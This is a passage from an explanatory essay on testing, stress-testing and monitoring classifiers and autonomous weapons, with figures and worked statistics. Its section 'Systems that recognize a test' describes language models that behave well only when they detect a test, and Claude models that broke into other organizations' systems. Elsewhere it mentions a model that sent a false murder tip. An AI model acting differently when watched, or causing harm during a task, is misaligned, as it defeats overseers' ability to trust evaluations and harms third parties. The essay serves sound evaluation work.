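β − 1/D

Case counts from the first weeks can be used to estimate this difference, but not β or D separately. The rate is 0.3 whether β is 1.3 and D is 1, or β is 0.4 and D is 10. Both pairs of values fit the early counts, but by the standard formula, about 3% of the population is infected at the peak in the first case and about 40% in the second. A study of how long patients stay infectious would help distinguish the two cases, but testing on a few random days held out from those early weeks would not.

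D'Amour and colleagues found the same problem in image classifiers. They trained 50 copies of the ResNet-50 network on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, changing only the random seed, which fixes the chance elements of training. They also made 30 copies of BiT, a larger network. The table gives the copies' average accuracy, with the standard deviation in percentage points in brackets.

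| Test photographs | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary held-out ones | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Brightness altered | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Contrast altered | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Familiar objects in unusual settings | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The ResNet-50 copies almost tied on ordinary photographs, but their scores on pixelated ones varied about 20 times as much. If those scores follow a bell curve, the best and worst of the 50 would typically be about 11 points apart. Accuracy on the ordinary photographs barely predicted which copies would do well on the altered ones. Two copies also gave different answers to 16% of the ordinary photographs, despite their nearly equal overall scores.

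However, most of the drop in the table does not come from the choice of seed. The average on pixelated photographs was 56 points below the average on ordinary ones, and picking the best seed would recover only about five of those points. All 50 copies did badly on pixelated photographs, with slight differences between them.

D'Amour and colleagues separate these two problems. In one study they cite, a network for diagnosing skin cancer relied on the ink that surgeons draw around suspicious lesions. The ink did predict cancer in that data, so a network that ignored it would have scored worse on held-out pictures. Retraining with a new seed won't fix this kind of fault. In an underspecified pipeline, by contrast, a network that used the right features would score just as well, but nothing in training favors it.

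A developer can get some idea of which problem she has by retraining several times and giving every copy a stress test, a test on inputs chosen to probe a particular behaviour. If some copies pass, the data allow a good solution, and she can look for a way to make training favour it. If all fail, she probably needs different data, though the data may not have rewarded the wrong feature. A type of network can also be strongly biased towards one behaviour, as the CoinRun agents seem to have been towards running right.

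D'Amour and colleagues used different random seeds to train ten copies of a network that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The copies' performance varied more on photographs from a type of camera missing from the training data than on the standard test set, and the smaller number of those photographs was unlikely to explain the difference. A clinic that bought such a camera could get a better or worse network depending on the seed. Across 1,000 versions of a genetic predictor of eye pressure, performance on British people was only weakly related to performance on people the study classed as non-British (a rank correlation of 0.135).

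Later papers extend this work to other fields. *Same Error, Different Function* (2026) applies it to financial time series and notes that when outcomes are partly random, as in credit decisions and healthcare, many models can fit about equally well. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) retrained a language model, changing only the random seed, and the results varied roughly twice as much as the sampling error that researchers usually quote. If a test has a sampling error of ±2 points and retraining adds ±4, the combined error is about ±4.5, so a new training method that scores three points higher may not be better.

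*Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) makes this correction for medical imaging. Earlier work, which did not account for the seed, had estimated that 86% of papers on classifying medical images had more than a 5% risk of wrongly claiming to beat a rival method. The paper's simulations show that such claims need more evidence when the seed is taken into account.

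A developer who trains many copies of a model and keeps the one that does best on a stress test needs a second test, not used in the choice, to find out how good that copy is. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) checked whether copies trained with different random seeds that did well on one test set also did well on another. It measured certified robustness, a mathematical guarantee that small changes to an input cannot alter the answer. The two sets of results agreed well for models that read handwritten digits, but for models trained on a collection called Mars Frost, the correlation was as low as 31.1%.

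### Writing down the disputed cases

A fuller test has six steps. Their order matters because people must agree on what belongs to the class before they can score a system. Suppose an army wants to test a camera system that should recognize enemy military trucks.

| Step | What the testers might use |
|---|---|
| 1. Write down disputed cases and have several people label them | An army truck full of wounded soldiers, a removal van that the army hired yesterday |
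| 2. Hold out whole families | Fuel tankers, after training without any |
| 3. Split the data by time | April's pictures, after training on those up to March |
| 4. Change one feature at a time | The same truck in green and in white |
| 5. Have an opposing team build decoys | Plywood trucks and new paint patterns |
| 6. Test things outside the class | Buses, tractors and fire engines |

First, the people who want the system write down every case that would make them hesitate. Several of them then label the cases separately, before anyone runs the system, so that its answers can't sway them. If five people label 200 cases and agree on 150, they can discuss the other 50. Some disagreements will turn out to be misreadings. In others, the group will find that it never had a view, as with Hart's toy car, and someone with authority has to settle the case and add the decision to the class description.

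A few cases may still have no agreed answer. The right response to these is to abstain, and the testers should score them separately. If 20 of the 200 cases are like this and the testers score them with the rest, the result can move by ten percentage points depending on whose labels they use. The airline benchmark may have had this problem.

Language models can help find disputed cases. *Mind the Gap* (2026) describes a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues that gave models scenarios in which the principles in their written specifications conflicted. Strong disagreement among their responses was a good predictor of a fault in the specification, such as a contradiction or an ambiguity. A company could give its instruction about unused files to several models and check the files they disagree about. Agreement would be weaker evidence that the instruction is clear, because the models were trained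 on much the same text and none of them has information about the accountant's script.

### Holding out families and later dates

Suppose a test set has 1,000 items, and 10 of them come from a family that was missing from the training data. The system gets 5 of those 10 wrong and everything else right. Its overall error is 5 in 1,000, or 0.5%, which looks excellent. If the new family later grows to 30% of all cases, and the system still gets half of them wrong, the family alone causes errors in

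0.30 × 50% = 15%

of cases. The system has not changed, and neither has its error rate on either kind of item.

Anyone who reported errors by family would see the problem, but ten items are too few to measure its size. Getting 5 of 10 wrong is consistent with a true error rate from about 19% to 81%, so the 15% could be as low as 6% or as high as 24%. With 100 errors on 200 items from the family, that 6% to 24% range would narrow to between 13% and 17%.

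Small groups can also produce false alarms. D'Amour and colleagues measured how much accuracy varied within each skin type across ten copies of a network that classifies skin conditions. For one of the four types they checked, the variation was larger than chance would easily explain (p = 0.03). But with four comparisons, chance alone would produce at least one result that extreme about 11% of the time. They call the result exploratory. A tester who got it should collect more pictures of that skin type before retraining.

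Reporting results by family isn't enough if the system trained on the same families. Testers should remove every example of one family from the training data, train the system, test it on that family, and repeat this for the others. A family should be whatever arrives together in real life, such as all the emails in one phishing campaign or all the trucks from one factory. If half of a campaign is in the training data and half is in the test, the filter may simply recognize the template. Pajola and colleagues' collections of email had a similar overlap.

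Testing whether a class generalizes as intended is easy in a toy world. Brown and Young created their own objects, so they could keep one colour and two shapes out of training, and 210 of their 276 test environments contained at least one object with an unfamiliar colour or shape. An army doesn't know what the enemy's next truck will look like. It can only test its detector on tankers that were left out of training and hope that the next truck differs no more from the training examples than those tankers do.

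Splitting the data by time comes closer to real novelty, because the tester doesn't choose what is new in the later data. Fernando and Komninos took a phishing filter trained on links from 2016, tested it on links from 2024, and found a large drop in detection. If they had shuffled links from all the years and held out a random tenth, the filter would have trained on some links from 2024, and the test would have hidden most of the decline.

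Everything the system learns from must predate the cutoff date, including any lists of suspicious addresses it consults. Where labels arrive late, as in card fraud, the developer must use only the labels she would have had on that date. Several cutoff dates are better than one, because a single month may be quiet. If a filter loses one point in the first three months after training and ten in the next three, the company also learns how often to retrain it.

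### Changing one feature at a time

In a contrast set, each item appears in two or more versions that differ in a single feature. A tester might take 100 photographs of green army trucks and digitally repaint the trucks white, then take 100 photographs of white civilian trucks and repaint those green. The colour should make no difference to the answer. A detector of army trucks that goes only by colour will get 200 of the 400 pictures right, but it will not get both versions right for any of the 200 trucks. Scoring by truck instead of by picture therefore shows that the detector relies on colour.

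Some changes to an input should change a classifier's answer. For example, if a tester replaces a bank's real address in a valid email with an imitation and changes nothing else, the email becomes phishing. A filter that gives both versions the same answer is ignoring the address, even if it does well on ordinary mail.

D'Amour and colleagues used contrast sets to compare 100 language models that rate how similar two sentences are. The models came from the same pipeline with different seeds, and their ratings on the standard test matched human ratings about equally well, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.90. The researchers had each model compare sentences like "a doctor is walking" with "a man is walking" and "a woman is walking". In some models, the preference for one sex closely followed the real share of women in each profession (a correlation of 0.7), while in others the link was much weaker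 (0.3). The standard test scores did not reveal this difference.

Testers can't vary every feature, and *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) suggests where to begin by formalizing the minimal stress test that can distinguish two models that fit the data equally well. If one copy of the truck detector relies on colour and another on shape, testers can tell them apart with a single white army truck. More green ones wouldn't help, because both copies would detect them.

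This step finds only the features that somebody thought to change. A detector may also react to traces of the editing rather than to the new colour. Painting a few real trucks would be a useful check for this.

### Decoys from an opposing team

A separate team should attack the system, because its developers will mostly try the tricks they have already defended against. The team should have at least as much access as a real opponent could get. For an army's drones, that means assuming the enemy will capture one and take it apart.

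The team should report how much time and money it took to fool the detector, not only the percentage of decoys that succeeded. Almost any system can be fooled with enough effort, so a figure like "8% of decoys succeeded" depends mainly on how hard the team tried. Lowd and Meek's measure was more useful, since they counted how many words a spammer had to add and how many test emails the spammer had to send. A team might report that building a dummy truck the detector accepts took four days and $600, which a general can compare with the price of the missile the truck would attract.

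After the developers fix the faults, the team needs to look for new tricks, because the old decoys alone will only show whether the system has memorized them. They are still worth keeping as a minimum, partly because retraining can bring back an old weakness. In a mathematical analysis of a simple kind of network, D'Amour and colleagues showed that a small, carefully chosen shift in the inputs can triple one model's errors while hardly affecting another model of equal accuracy. So a detector that resisted every decoy in March may have a different weakness after an update in April.

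If the team finds nothing in two weeks, that is some reassurance, but an enemy with two years could still find something.

### Things outside the class

The last step answers Moyes's objection, in his paper for Article 36, that testing a heat-seeking weapon only on armoured vehicles can't show that it targets nothing else. The testers have to find out what else sets it off and tell the commander in practical terms, such as "It also fires at buses and at tractors under load", because a commander can't use a table of infrared readings.

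The testers should begin with a list of what is actually present where the system will operate, and then try each kind of thing often enough to estimate a rate. Suppose they drive civilian vehicles past the weapon 300 times and it never triggers. If its true rate of false triggers is p and the trials are independent, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)^300. Setting this equal to 5% gives

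p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1%

If 300 trials produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 1%, because at any higher rate the chance of seeing no failures would have been less than 5%. The bound after n trials without a failure is about 3/n, so it is 10% after 30 trials and 0.1% after 3,000.

Whether 1% is good enough depends on the traffic. If 100 civilian vehicles pass the weapon every hour, that is 2,400 a day, and a rate of 1% would mean 24 false triggers. To rule out an average of more than one a day, the testers would need about 7,200 trials without a false trigger.

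The trials must also be independent. Driving one bus past the weapon 300 times reveals very little about how it will respond to other buses. And if the weapon fails a trial, the developers need new trials after they fix the fault, because they will have adjusted the system to pass the old ones.

Above all, the bound applies only to the mix that the testers sampled. Let q be the share of things in real use that are unlike anything in the test. In the worst case the system gets all of these wrong, so its error rate could be as high as

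(1 − q) × 1% + q

If q is 5%, this comes to about 6%. A million clean trials would shrink the first term almost to zero but wouldn't reduce the 5%. Real systems will usually do better than the worst case. Holding out families gives some idea of how much better, but the number of families matters more than the number of items. If a detector handles all 20 held-out families, the 95% upper bound on the share of new families it fails on is still about 14%, even with a thousand pictures of each. That figure also assumes that future families resemble the 20 as closely as the 20 resemble one another.

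### What the Pentagon requires of weapons tests

The U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023), which replaced a 2012 version, covers several of these steps. Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must go through realistic testing that gives "sufficient confidence" that they will work as expected in the field, against adversaries who adapt and take practical countermeasures. A test without an opposing team would be hard to reconcile with this requirement. The weapons must also finish an engagement within the time and area the commander intended. If they can't, they must break it off or ask the operator before continuing.

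Many autonomous weapons need the approval of three senior officials before formal development and again before the armed forces receive them. An approved weapon needs a new review if changes to its algorithms, missions, environment, intended targets or expected countermeasures take it outside what the officials approved. The same list is sensible for a company, since replacing the language model behind an agent changes the algorithm, and deploying a fraud filter in a new country changes the environment.

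The directive has large exceptions. It does not apply to mines, so it doesn't cover the pressure mine. Operator-supervised weapons that defend bases and crewed ships against sudden or massed attacks don't need the senior approvals, but they must still meet the testing requirements. Patriot would probably fall under that exception. Its tests had revealed the misclassifications before the loss of the Tornado, but the Army relied on operators to catch them.

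Joshua Hughes, writing as a doctoral student in law at Lancaster University, doubts that testing is enough for weapons that recognize targets by deep learning. Such systems can appear to work as intended when they do not, and people can rarely follow how they reach a decision. He would keep them out of fully autonomous weapons unless they can be made to understand context and explain their decisions. Contrast sets weaken this argument a little, because a tester can use them to discover that a detector relies on colour even if the detector cannot explain its decisions. But the tester has to suspect colour first, and the detector may have learned a feature that no person would think of.

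The directive may soon change. On 5 June 2026, a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update it and ordered a review every year after that. According to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, this is the directive's first fixed revision cycle. The memorandum's stated aim, as the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego quotes it, is to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment".

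A week later, Senator Gallego (2026) asked the defence secretary how he would limit the risks of any revision that compressed testing or reduced human judgement over the use of force. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) quotes Gallego's warning that weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire and harm to civilians. In late July, Noah Tan's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) still described the update as pending. The 90-day deadline passed on 3 September, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon has since issued a new version.

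A yearly review could improve safety, since target sets and countermeasures change much faster than once a decade. But shorter testing leaves more uncertainty about false triggers. If a programme cuts its trials from 3,000 to 300, a clean record can rule out only false trigger rates above 1%, instead of those above 0.1%.

### Systems that recognize a test

All these calculations assume that the system behaves in a test as it would in use. In 2015 US regulators announced that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognize an emissions test and to run their full pollution controls only then. The cars passed honestly conducted tests for years. Researchers found the discrepancy by measuring the exhaust on the road.

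A language model could learn to do this without being programmed to. Barzdukas and colleagues noted that leading models can often tell a test from real use. If training includes many obvious tests and rewards a model for being careful in them, the model could learn to be careful only when a task looks like a test.

Suppose a model recognizes 90% of its tests as tests and behaves perfectly in those. Then only about 30 of 300 clean trials provide evidence of how it behaves in use, and the upper bound on its failure rate rises from 1% to about 10%. Testers will rarely know the share of tests the model recognizes, so they can't simply correct for it.

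A model can also mistake real use for a test. The Claude models that broke into other organizations' systems had been told they were in a simulation, and an action that is harmless in a simulation may be a crime outside it. It would be better to train a model to act the same way whether or not it believes the situation is real, though this is hard to check because a model's behavior in a test may depend on that belief.

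Testers can also vary how much a task looks like a test. They might give an agent the same clean-up task twice, once on a drive full of invented names and round numbers and once on a copy of a real company's drive. If the agent deletes more freely on the copy, tests on invented data are misleading. If it behaves the same on both, it may be consistent, or it may have recognized both as tests.

Another test is to run the system on live cases without letting it act, while the old system or a person makes the decisions. A bank can do this with a new fraud model for months and compare its scores with the frauds customers later report. This method works less well for agents. The next web page an agent sees depends on what it clicked on the last one, so a record of somebody else's clicks soon stops matching what the agent would have seen.

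### Monitoring after release, and when to withdraw

Testing has to continue once the system is in use, because the mix of cases it encounters will change. The U.S. Department of Defense requires the armed services to watch for changes in a weapon's design or environment that call for more testing. It also requires clear procedures for switching functions off and the ability to deactivate systems that behave in unintended ways.

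The people in charge should decide before release what result will make them withdraw the system. Otherwise they will be deciding after they have spent the money, when the first bad figures could still be explained as bad luck. Suppose a company expects its filter to be wrong 1% of the time. Each week, reviewers check a random sample of 500 decisions, and the company will suspend the filter if they find 12 or more errors.

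| True error rate | Errors expected in the sample | Chance of suspension in any week |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5 | About 0.5% |
| 2% | 10 | About 30% |
| 3% | 15 | About 82% |

With this rule, the company would suspend a properly working filter about once every three and a half years. It would usually catch a tripling of errors within a week or two, and a doubling in about three weeks. If that is too slow, the company can check more decisions, or lower the limit and accept more false alarms.

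The sample has to include cases on which the system did nothing, or the company will never find its false negatives. It also has to include cases whose correct classification nobody would otherwise learn, such as payments that the bank declined. When the correct classification takes months to learn, the company needs earlier warning signs, such as a rise in the share of cases that look unfamiliar or that the system refers to a person.

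Some errors are serious enough that a single case, such as shooting down a friendly aircraft, should make an air force stop and find out why. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders kept using the Patriot batteries. They had a reason to accept some risk, since Iraq was still firing ballistic missiles. A rule written beforehand might not have led to a different decision, but before the war somebody would have had to weigh the danger to friendly aircraft against the danger from missiles.

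Michigan had no such excuse. If the agency had decided at the start to suspend automatic findings if, say, fewer than half were upheld on appeal, it would have stopped the system as soon as anyone added up the appeals and saw that only 8% were. The decision should also rest with someone who, unlike the agency, doesn't gain from the errors.

Detecting errors quickly matters as much as making few of them. Anthropic found the false murder tip ten weeks after its model sent it. If an agent makes one serious mistake in 10,000 tasks and performs 5,000 tasks a day, it will make about 35 such mistakes before anyone notices if detection takes ten weeks, and one or two if it takes three days.

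### Limits on time, area and actions

No set of tests can include every novel instance, and monitoring reveals a new kind of error only after the system has made it. The operator therefore also has to limit the harm a system could do if it got every unfamiliar thing wrong. For example, if 5% of the civilian vehicles around the weapon with 300 clean trials are again unlike any in the test, then in the worst case it triggers on about 6% of all the civilian vehicles around it.

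| Limit on the weapon | Civilian vehicles it meets | Worst-case false triggers |
|---|---|---|
| One day | 2,400 | About 143 |
| One hour | 100 | About 6 |
| A single strike | Up to 2,400 | 1 |

Unlike another thousand trials, these limits work even if the testers have overlooked something. A limit on area does this by keeping the weapon away from traffic.

For software, the most useful limit is often on the actions it may take. The holding folder for unused files is one such limit, and leaving accusations of benefit fraud to a person is another. Both have drawbacks, because files pile up in the folder and people have to investigate the cases the computer flags.

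An operator can loosen the limits as evidence comes in. A bank might let a new model decide 1% of payments for some months, then 10%, and then all of them, as long as the weekly checks stay clean. This works while the bank handles the same kinds of payments. If it starts to serve another country, the clean record comes from a different mix of payments than the model now handles, and the testers should start again from the disputed cases.
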